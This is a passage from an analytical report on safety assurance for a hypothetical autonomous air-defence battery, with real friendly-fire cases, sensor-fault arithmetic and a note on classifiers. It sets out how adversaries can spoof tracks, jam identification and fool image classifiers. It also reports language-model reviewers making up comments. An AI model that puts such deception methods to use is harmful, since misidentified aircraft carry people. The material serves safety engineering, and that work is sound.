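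### Learned components

A machine-learning classifier learns its procedure from many examples. Image-recognition models can contain hundreds of millions of learned numbers, most of which have no meaning an engineer could check by reading them. Code analysis therefore reveals little about when the battery's camera will mistake an airliner for a bomber. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. It advises testers to join a project early and to supplement physical tests with formal methods (mathematically rigorous analysis).

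Researchers at the University of York published a more specific method in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It gives engineers a pattern for the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component, and takes them through six stages. For the battery's camera, these would go roughly as follows:

1. Set the scope. The engineers state what the battery needs from the classifier, and where and when it will work.
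2. Write requirements for the classifier. "Don't attack airliners" becomes "mistake no more than one in 7,300 silent airliners and friendly aircraft for bombers, in daylight, at up to 15 km".
3. Justify the data. The pictures have to include airliners seen head-on, against the sun and through haze, in sensible proportions and with correct labels.
4. Train the model, and explain why this design and training method suit the requirements.
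5. Verify the model with data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Install it in the battery, and check that it still meets the requirements with the real camera and that the battery detects when conditions go outside the agreed scope.

The main benefit of AMLAS is that each stage connects a statistical result to a hazard. A commander learns very little from a figure of 99.9% accuracy, because the images may have been easy and most of the errors may involve airliners. AMLAS requires someone to explain why that accuracy, on those images, is enough to prevent wrong attacks in this sector.

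The figure of one in 7,300 has to come from the hazard analysis for the whole battery, not from AMLAS. AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed. It also does little to show that the data will still be representative once an enemy starts repainting its aircraft, which the separate argument about deception has to address.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) doubts that evidence about the learned component will be enough by itself. It said that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case, and that it could not yet prescribe a way to resolve them without "architectural mitigation". This means designers have to surround the AI with other parts that limit the damage when it is wrong. The battery's cap of four launches is one such limit.

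### Testing and retesting under official rules

The 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons applies the same testing duties to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the military buys them. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, repeated cyber tests, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, it requires further testing of any change to the system to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

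How much retesting a change needs depends on what it does. If an update gives the battery a night mode that works without the camera, the department requires extra tests of the battery's behaviour in this new operating state. If the update also lets the software switch from asking for approval to firing by itself, it changes which states can follow which others, and may require new operational tests of the whole system. The armed service that owns the battery also has to watch for changes in the battery's surroundings, since a new airport nearby could invalidate the old tests even if the software stays the same.

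The department also wants testers to confirm that they can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, so that the force can correct bad behaviour. But reprogramming makes it harder to accumulate the large number of trials needed. An update that trains the classifier to recognise a repainted bomber may also change how it classifies airliners, and strictly speaking the 22,000 clean trials tested only the old version. Engineers can run the old recordings through the new version overnight to check whether it has lost any abilities. But if they use the same recordings after every update and fix whatever fails, the classifier gradually becomes fitted to the test.

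A well-divided case limits this damage. If an update changes only the classifier, the proof for the limit-checking computer and the tests of the release hardware remain valid, as long as the update can't affect them. The engineers have to redo only the identification claim and anything that depends on it. This is a strong practical reason to keep the limit-checking computer separate.

American testers also have recent guidance in two US Department of Defense documents. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development.

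Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It separates compulsory requirements ("must") from good practice ("should"). According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, projects should include AI risks in their wider safety cases and monitor performance continuously. The ministry doesn't publish a list of acceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

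JSP 936 is less strict in practice than its written requirements suggest. The ministry calls it an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development, and tells teams that can't meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The accompanying guidance is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a military ethics project, so outsiders can read the requirements for British projects but not the detailed guidance on how to meet them. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is a report on the practical difficulties of implementing the policy.

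### Cases written to confirm a decision

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people can write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. People involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

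Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this is a weakness of the method, not just of one careless team. In her view, people asked by an employer to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The Pentagon framework shows how easily this bias can arise. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as an argument "demonstrating that an assurance claim" is true, and one of their aims is to get AI into use faster. Under that definition, a team that examines the battery honestly and concludes that it isn't safe enough hasn't produced an assurance case.

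The first answer from defenders of the method is independent review, in which a separate authority accepts or rejects the case after the developer has checked it. Yu and colleagues report that reviewers often know less about the system than its developers do and have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, so they may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also tried four language models as reviewers, all now more than a year old. The models found some real problems, but their comments were sometimes made up or too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Another difficulty with weapons is that the reviewer may work for the department that wants to field them, as with the senior approval that some autonomous weapons need.

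A second answer is to make counter-arguments, or defeaters, part of the case. The army could pay a separate team to attack the battery's case and judge that team by the defeaters it finds. Each defeater would stay in the diagram with its reply, so later readers could see which doubts the authors had answered and which they had merely accepted. This would address Leveson's objection quite directly, because the separate team would have a reason to look for danger. It works less well for dangers that neither team has thought of. The army should also fix the pass mark before the tests begin, since a team that has already seen two failures in 22,000 trials will be tempted to decide that two is acceptable.

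Experience in service can reveal what both teams missed. Kapusta and colleagues want any declaration of assurance to depend on continued checks and to lapse if they stop. Monitoring a weapon is harder than monitoring a car, because a crew may never learn what it shot down 20 km away. But the crew can also count near misses, such as times when the camera labelled an airliner as a bomber and an operator refused the shot.

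The army can decide in advance how many of these mistakes it will tolerate. The camera classifies about 730 friendly and civilian aircraft a year, so if the claimed error rate of one in 7,300 is right, the chance of two or more mistakes in a year is about 0.5%. A second mistake within a year would be good evidence that the case is wrong, and the approval could require that an operator again approve each of the battery's attacks until engineers have found the cause.

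## Loss of a sensor

The assurance case for the example battery claims that each track follows one real object. That claim has to hold even if a radar fails, a camera freezes or a launcher loses its north reference. The engineers therefore need to show that if a sensor fails, degrades or goes out of alignment, the battery detects the fault and loses permission to fire before its picture of the sky becomes unsafe to act on.

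This claim has three parts: the system detects the fault, contains it and moves to a safe state. Containment means keeping the bad data out of decisions about targets, and removing release consent when too little good data remains. For the battery, moving to a safe state usually means holding fire, marking its tracks as out of date and showing the operator why.

| Part | Main evidence | What could still go wrong |
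|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tests in which engineers unplug the radar, freeze the camera or turn the launcher a few degrees, and time the response | A kind of fault that nobody thought to introduce |
| Containment | Proof that the consent program sends nothing without a fresh "healthy" signal from each sensor | A sensor that reports itself healthy while its data are wrong |
| Safe state | Timed drills on live equipment, including failures with a missile in flight | An attack that arrives while the battery is holding fire |

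If a sensor fails once in 1,000 engagements and the battery detects 99% of failures, an undetected failure affects one engagement in 100,000. To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, testers would have to introduce about 300 faults and see the battery detect every one, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that occur in service.

Containment works best when the battery requires regular confirmation that the sensor is working. If the battery instead relies on a fault message, a cut cable can block that message along with the data.

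*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation. For example, stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. An interceptor already in the air can't stop as easily as a launcher on the ground can. If the radar fails during the interceptor's flight, the battery has to abort the missile or let its seeker guide it the rest of the way, and the right choice depends on what else the seeker might find.

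### Silent sensors and wrong ones

Software can detect a silent sensor fairly easily by starting a timer after each update. Suppose the radar updates every track once a second, the battery registers a fault after 3 seconds without an update, and release consent takes another 0.2 seconds to switch off. The battery then loses permission to fire 3.2 seconds after the last good update.

A timer that checks for late data cannot detect a sensor that is wrong but plausible, because the sensor keeps sending well-formed data on time. If the radar is 2 degrees out of alignment, an aircraft 15 km away appears about 520 m from its true position. Its track still moves smoothly at a believable speed, and so does every other track, because the whole picture has turned by the same angle.

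To catch a radar error, the battery has to compare the radar with something else, such as a landmark at a known bearing or an airliner that broadcasts its own position. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third sensor, the software can reject the reading that differs from the other two, but this can fail if two sensors share the same fault. Engineers also have to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. A tight limit catches small errors but causes more unnecessary stops.

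Wrong but plausible data can also make a weapon miss a real threat. In February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found that a rounding error had grown over more than 100 hours of continuous operation, until the system's time calculation was off by about a third of a second. The battery therefore looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

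### A missing friendly reply

An aircraft's failure to reply to a query is weak evidence that it is hostile, even when the battery's query device works. If the device has failed, the battery will receive no replies from any aircraft in the sector.

In the earlier example of 100 aircraft a day, a broken query device silences the 49 friendly military aircraft that would otherwise have answered:

| | Query device working | Query device broken |
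|---|---|---|
| Silent aircraft with no matching flight plan | 12 | 61 |
| Enemy bombers among them | 10 | 10 |
| Share that is hostile | 83% | 16% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often hostile aircraft stay silent than friendly ones do:

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{friendly})} = \frac{1}{0.02} = 50 \quad \text{with a working device, and} \quad \frac{1}{1} = 1 \quad \text{with a broken one.}$$

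A ratio of 1 means silence is no evidence. When the alternative is that the aircraft is an airliner, the ratio is always 1, since airliners never answer military queries. Even with a ratio of 50, silence can't establish that an aircraft is hostile, because it only shifts the odds based on other information.

The grant's requirement for two unanswered queries doesn't help here, because both go through the same device. The camera then has to recognize 51 friendly and civilian aircraft a day instead of two. At the camera's claimed error rate of one in 7,300, the battery would attack one of them every 143 days on average, instead of one every ten years.

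Software should therefore record "no reply" and "no working query" as different results. The crew could also mount a friendly transponder on a nearby mast and have the battery query it every few seconds. If the mast doesn't answer, an aircraft's silence should not be treated as evidence about whether it is friendly.

### Stale tracks

When updates stop, tracking software usually predicts an object's position by assuming that it keeps the same speed and heading. An object that can accelerate at $a$ may be up to $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ away from that prediction after $t$ seconds. For an aircraft able to accelerate at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, that is

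$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 5^2 = 250 \text{ m after 5 seconds, and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000 \text{ m after 10 seconds.}$$

Any error in the last measured position or speed makes the region larger.

Permission to attack should lapse once another object could lie inside that region, because a missile sent there may find the wrong one. Suppose that the radar fails while it is tracking a bomber and an airliner that are a distance $d$ apart. If the software allows both of them 20 m/s², their two regions meet after

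$$t = \sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}.$$

For aircraft 2 km apart, the limit is 10 seconds. A battery that loses permission after 3.2 seconds is well within this limit, but it is too slow for aircraft less than about 200 m apart. It would then need a shorter timer or a rule against firing at anything that close to another aircraft.

An airliner can't manoeuvre that hard. If the software assumed 3 m/s² for anything it had labelled an airliner, permission would last longer, but the calculation would depend on the classifier being right. A region with no known aircraft may also not be empty, because a failed radar can't detect new arrivals. The battery therefore needs a maximum track age even if the sky looked clear.

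The calculation also has to cover the missile's flight. If the radar fails at launch, the target can be 450 m from its predicted position after a 6.7-second flight, and 9 km from it after a 30-second flight. A long-range shot therefore needs radar contact until the missile's own seeker has found the target.

### Two sensors with a shared cause of failure

Adding a second sensor seems to solve most of this. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 engagements and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of failures come from a cause that disables both sensors. They then fail together in about

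$$0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$$

of engagements, or once in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Coincidental failures add less than 2% to this figure.

The 5% is an assumption. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor and often use values between 1% and 10% for duplicated equipment. It could easily be higher in combat, where one explosion can damage both sensors or the generator that powers them.

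The calculation also helps designers choose improvements. A third sensor of the same kind adds little protection if the shared cause disables all three. Making each sensor ten times as reliable reduces joint failures to one in 200,000, provided the shared fraction stays at 5%. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% reduces them to about one in 91,000. Designers can reduce the fraction this far by combining, say, a radar with a heat-sensing camera from another supplier and giving each its own software and power.

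Even two very different sensors may share a reference. If the crew aligns both with the same wrong north, their bearings will agree, and comparing them will make the crew more confident without revealing the error.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that is too complex to verify. Engineers add a monitor simple enough to verify, which checks the controller's behaviour against a few conditions. If the controller is about to violate one, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. American F-16 fighters carry a similar device that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, although it overrides a pilot, who may have passed out, instead of a complex controller.

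Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot for inspecting rooms that contain radioactive material. A separate software agent monitors whether the robot obeys its safety rules and corrects it if it doesn't. Engineers use formal methods to verify the agent.

In the battery, the second computer that controls release consent could check the age of the target's track and the time since each sensor last passed a health test, as well as the limits in the grant. These two checks only compare numbers with limits, so a proof can cover every possible input to them, however complicated the classifier is.

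But the proof holds only if the inputs are right. The monitor protects against faulty software in the controller, but if both take the target's position from the same misaligned radar, the monitor will apply the area limit to the wrong place and allow the shot.

The remedy is to give the monitor its own input, which can be much less accurate than the main sensor. A compass accurate to 5 degrees is useless for aiming a missile, but it would reveal that a radar was 100 degrees out.

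### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces, and it expected a counterattack. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner.

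Iranian investigators then blamed a misaligned launcher. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the unit had moved and its crew had not correctly realigned the system with north. Every bearing the operator saw was 107 degrees too large (105 in Iran's final report of March 2021). The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

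The operator detected the aircraft at 02:43:56 UTC. After 25 seconds he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds later without a reply, and fired a second missile 30 seconds after that. (The times are accurate to about 3 seconds.)

The investigators described a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They said that preventing any one of them would have saved the aircraft. But the misalignment gave a false direction that made the wrong identification much more likely, so the system did not have four independent safeguards.

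An operator who couldn't reach the centre had no authority to fire. Procedure therefore gave the unit a safe state, but evidently nothing in the launcher enforced it. MIL-STD-882 ranks procedures as the weakest kind of remedy, and this case illustrates why.

The radar was wrong but plausible, because it showed a real aircraft moving smoothly. The airliner's transponder was working, and ground stations were receiving the position it broadcast. Comparing that position with the radar track would have exposed the error at once.

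There were earlier chances to notice the error too. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, by a forensic team with access to classified information, lists nine other flights that left the same airport that morning, four of them after the time Iran said the unit had moved. If the unit was operating, those four should also have appeared to come from the southwest, and its commanders should have asked why. The Canadian team doubted Iran's claim that the unit was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off.

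The military had also cleared flight 752 to start its engines, a step that Iran had introduced that night to prevent this kind of mistake. So part of the air-defence network had information that the flight was civilian. Iran has not said whether anyone passed this information to the operator.

The evidence for the misalignment comes mainly from Iran, which had an interest in blaming one crew. Canada wasn't neutral either, since it had lost 55 citizens and was pressing Iran for answers. Its team still considered the misalignment likely, but could not confirm that the operator tried to send his message and found no evidence that jamming had stopped it. The launcher was probably misaligned, but this probably would not have brought down the airliner if commanders had been checking the unit's picture or controlling its permission to fire.

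### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 fighters in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. Another passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

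Several of the ship's sources of information were in poor condition. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on intermittent faults in the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends the same kind of radio query as the example battery. One symptom was "stale IFF video", which presumably means old replies stayed on the screen. Link 16, the data network through which aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

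The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF equipment wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew therefore had no reason to discount a missing IFF reply, even though it no longer showed whether an aircraft was friendly.

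A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was partly due to software and that it affected ships across the fleet. Another warship asked to double-check the Gettysburg's identification could therefore have had the same fault, making this an example of common-cause failure.

The Navy nevertheless put most of the blame on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but no equipment faults. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had, and found that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. They also concluded that watch crews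 across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

Both explanations can be true. Better teamwork might well have saved the jet, but the crew had to compensate for a failure they didn't know about. The published investigation is too heavily redacted to show how much each fault contributed.

Supervision after the first shot was also too slow. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

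### The cost of holding fire

Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. A cruiser that held fire whenever its IFF equipment malfunctioned would have been an easy target for some of those attacks. Designers therefore have to limit how often, for how long and how completely a sensor fault disarms a weapon.

If real faults and false alarms together stop the battery from firing 0.5% of the time, one bomber in 200 will, on average, arrive during an outage. A second battery covering the same sector would reduce this to one in 40,000 if the two batteries' outages were independent, but only to about one in 3,700 if 5% of outages had a common cause.

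Short outages do much less harm than long ones. If tracking, identifying and checking a lone bomber take 40 of the 93 seconds before the last useful launch, the battery can lose up to 53 seconds and still fire in time. Designers can use that margin to set a target for how quickly a sensor should restart. They also need to keep an intermittent fault from repeatedly switching permission on and off, for example by requiring 10 seconds of consistent data before permission is restored.

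The battery also doesn't have to lose all its permissions at once:

| What has failed | What the battery may still do |
|---|---|
| Camera | Attack a track that an operator approves after checking with headquarters |
| Query device | Attack a track that headquarters has confirmed as hostile from other evidence |
| Radar, for longer than the maximum track age | Launch nothing, and hand the sector to a neighbouring battery |
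| Alignment check | Launch nothing until the crew has realigned the radar |

Commanders can further reduce the harm from losing a sensor by making identification less dependent on any one device. For instance, they can have friendly aircraft return along agreed routes at agreed heights, so that the crew still has some basis for identifying them if the query device breaks.

A commander under heavy attack may still prefer the risk of a wrong shot to the risk of holding fire. Some military equipment has a "battle short" switch that bypasses protective interlocks in such emergencies. If the battery has one, using it should count as a new grant of authority from someone entitled to give it, with its own area and an expiry time of a few minutes. Otherwise crews may get used to fighting with a sensor they can't rely on. The Gettysburg's identification and data-link faults had gone on for weeks before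 the ship fired at friendly jets.

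## False and spoofed tracks

A battery can display a false track even when all its sensors work. A flock of birds may produce a convincing echo, the software may mislabel an airliner, or an adversary may deceive the sensors or the data links. Engineers call a track spoofed if an adversary has created or altered it. The assurance case has to show that a false track, whatever its cause, doesn't gather enough supporting evidence for the battery to attack it.

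"Enough support" can be defined as a probability threshold. If a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the threshold is 90%. A designer might argue that this protects against false tracks because one sensor can't reach 90% by itself and a false track can't fool two. That argument holds if the sensors' errors are independent, but an adversary will try to make both sensors err together.

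| What is false | Evidence at fault | How it can happen by accident | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object: nothing is there | Radar detections | Clutter, or interference from another radar | A sensor that works on a different physical principle |
| The identity: an airliner appears as a bomber | The classifier's label, or a missing friendly reply | A broken transponder | A valid reply, a flight plan, or a longer look |
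| The position: a real aircraft appears somewhere else | Bearings and ranges | A launcher with the wrong north, as near Tehran in 2020 | A sensor with its own reference |
| The report: another unit appears to have seen something | Messages on the data link | A neighbouring battery passes on its own mistake | A signature, plus a record of which sensor made the measurement |

An adversary can deliberately cause any of these errors. A missile fired at empty sky kills nobody in the air, but four of them would use up the battery's whole grant just before the real bombers arrived. A false identity is the most dangerous error because there are people in the misidentified aircraft.

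### Two sensors, or one sensor counted twice

Suppose that 1 track in 100 is hostile, so that the odds before any other evidence are 1 to 99. The radar and the camera each favour "hostile" by 50 to 1, which means that each is 50 times as likely to give that label to a hostile aircraft as to anything else. If their errors are independent, the two ratios multiply:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 50 \times 50 \approx 25.3, \quad \text{so} \quad P(\text{hostile}) = \frac{25.3}{26.3} \approx 96\%.$$

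Now suppose that the camera's software takes the radar's label as its starting point and merely repeats it. The camera then adds nothing:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 50 \approx 0.51, \quad \text{so} \quad P(\text{hostile}) = \frac{0.51}{1.51} \approx 34\%.$$

The operator sees the same two matching labels in both cases, but the battery should fire at 96% and hold fire at 34%.

An adversary can make two independent sensors little better than one. A sensor could have a ratio of 50 to 1 because it labels every hostile aircraft correctly but also labels 2% of harmless tracks "hostile". If two such sensors err independently, both mislabel a harmless track 0.04% of the time. If an adversary deceives both about 1% of harmless tracks, that rate rises to about 1.04%. The combined ratio then falls from 2,500 to about 96, and the probability that a track both label "hostile" is hostile falls from 96% to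 49%.

Engineers can measure the 2% on a test range, but not the 1%, which depends on what the enemy decides to do. An enemy may go a year without deceiving anyone, then choose the time, aircraft and weather that best suit the deception. Both sensors will report the chosen track as "hostile" whether or not it is, so their agreement is no evidence. An enemy will also look for the rare conditions in which a sensor makes mistakes and create them as often as it can. A ratio measured when nobody was choosing the cases is therefore an upper limit on the strength of the evidence in wartime.

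### What each defence proves

Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes deception harder. A radar measures reflected radio waves, and a heat camera measures warmth. If both detect something at the same place and time, it is probably a real object, because an adversary would have had to deceive both sensors consistently to fake it. This doesn't establish whose object it is, since an airliner also reflects radio waves and has hot engines. Its measured position may also be wrong if both sensors rely on the same incorrect north reference.

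Software can also check whether a real object could move the way a track does. If an aircraft seems to have covered 3 km between two radar updates a second apart, at least one of the detections is wrong, because no jet flies at 3,000 m/s. Failing this check is strong evidence that a track is false, but passing it is only weak evidence that the track is genuine. Passing is no evidence that the track is hostile, because airliners move plausibly too.

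On an authenticated data link, reports from other units carry the same kind of signature as orders to fire. The signature stops an outsider from forging a report, but if someone has deceived a neighbouring battery's radar, that battery will unknowingly sign a false report.

Signatures also can't prevent double counting. Suppose that the example battery's radar labels a track hostile and the battery shares the label. A neighbouring battery with no view of the aircraft passes the label to headquarters as its own, and headquarters sends it back. Software that counted these as three independent reports would calculate

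$$\frac{50^3}{99} \approx 1{,}263, \quad \text{or a probability of } 99.9\%.$$

Every message is genuine, but only one sensor has seen the aircraft, so the right answer is still 34%. The software can count each measurement once if every report carries a record of which sensor made the measurement and when. If the record is missing, the cautious rule is to assume the reports share an origin and use only the strongest. Under this rule, the battery will sometimes discard real confirmation and let a bomber through.

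### Encrypted identification confirms friends only

Encrypted IFF gives the best evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but it can't show that one is hostile. The battery sends a coded challenge, and only a transponder with the current secret key can produce the right reply. In the earlier example, 49 of the 50 friendly military aircraft reply. Even if captured equipment let one enemy bomber in 1,000 reply too, a valid reply would be 4,900 times as likely to come from one of those friends as from one of the ten bombers.

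Encryption protects the reply that identifies an aircraft as friendly, but an enemy without the key can still make a friendly aircraft seem silent by jamming the query or the reply. A battery that treats silence as grounds for attack therefore relies on the part of the system that an enemy can most easily corrupt, even if its encryption has never been broken.

Positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile has to come from something else, such as where it took off, what it has already attacked, or what it looks like. The battery gets most of this evidence from the camera.

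### How robust is target recognition?

Armed forces publish little about how well their classifiers resist deception. Most of the public evidence comes from civilian image-recognition models, and it suggests that classifiers resist it poorly.

In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported tests of image-recognition models on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes. Their best model labelled about 94% of the photographs correctly. When software made tiny changes to each picture to mislead the model, its accuracy fell to about 74%, the highest reported at the time. Models trained in the ordinary way score close to zero on the same test. The researchers projected that far more data and computing power would raise accuracy only to about 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the changes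 made it unclear what the picture showed.

Suppose deception affected the battery's camera to a similar degree, so that it labelled 26% of harmless aircraft "hostile" instead of 2%. Its ratio would fall from 50 to just under 4, and the combined probability from the two sensors would fall from 96% to 66%.

These results may overstate the danger to a weapon. In the laboratory, the attacker can alter every pixel of the image, whereas an enemy in the field can alter only the physical scene, which the camera views from far away and in changing light. But altering a physical object can also deceive a classifier. In 2018, American researchers altered the appearance of a real stop sign, and a classifier misread it in about 85% of the video frames taken from a moving car. They had tailored the alteration to that classifier, which is now very old.

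Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a military test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system trained to detect people. The system detected none of them, because they moved or covered themselves in ways its training data didn't include. The account is anecdotal and concerns missed people rather than false targets, but the Marines evaded the system without special equipment or knowledge of its software.

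Some classifiers can warn that an image is unlike their training data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that this warning helps only if the rest of the system acts on it. The battery, for example, could ignore the camera's label for that track, which would leave it with the radar's 34% and no permission to fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although no enemy had deceived them. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war. Two of eleven engagements were therefore attacks on friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% rate that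 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

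The British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, when they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, and a check on plausible motion would not have helped, because the aircraft really was descending that way.

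Both ends of the IFF exchange had problems. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so its crew didn't know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery's encrypted query worked, but the battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the shootdown more likely, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

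The board also blamed the US Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports US Central Command's finding that the transponder failure caused the misidentification and that the crew followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful to designers because transponders often fail, and a battery that needs every friendly transponder to work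 will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The software had labelled the jet as a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. If two batteries use the same kind of radar and the same classification rules, an aircraft that looks like a missile to one will often look like a missile to the other, so their agreement is much closer to the 34% case than to the 96% case.

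A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database reports that Patriot operators saw false missile tracks, some for friendly aircraft and some for objects that didn't exist. The account comes from *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention such tracks, and its full report is classified, so it is hard to know how much weight the claim deserves.

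The public summary does give a real base rate. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, against nine ballistic missile engagements, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. At those odds, even two independent sensors that each favoured "hostile" by 50 to 1 would leave a probability of only

$$\frac{2{,}500}{2{,}500 + 4{,}000} \approx 38\%.$$

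Real ballistic missiles are fast and steep enough to give much stronger evidence than 50 to 1. But the board judged that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, two shootdowns would mean one fatal error per million, so a system can be extremely reliable on each track and still kill friendly forces in crowded airspace.

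The board wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many exercises before it. (NATO forces have since adopted a successor with stronger encryption.) The board also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of tracks between systems, and more control by operators. The corridors are probably the most robust of these measures, because they change the base rate and don't depend on transponders.

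### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which had mistaken the jets for a threat during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

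No official explanation of the mistake appears to have been published by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. It also mentions a September report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which it describes as covering equipment losses between April and June, after the shootdown.

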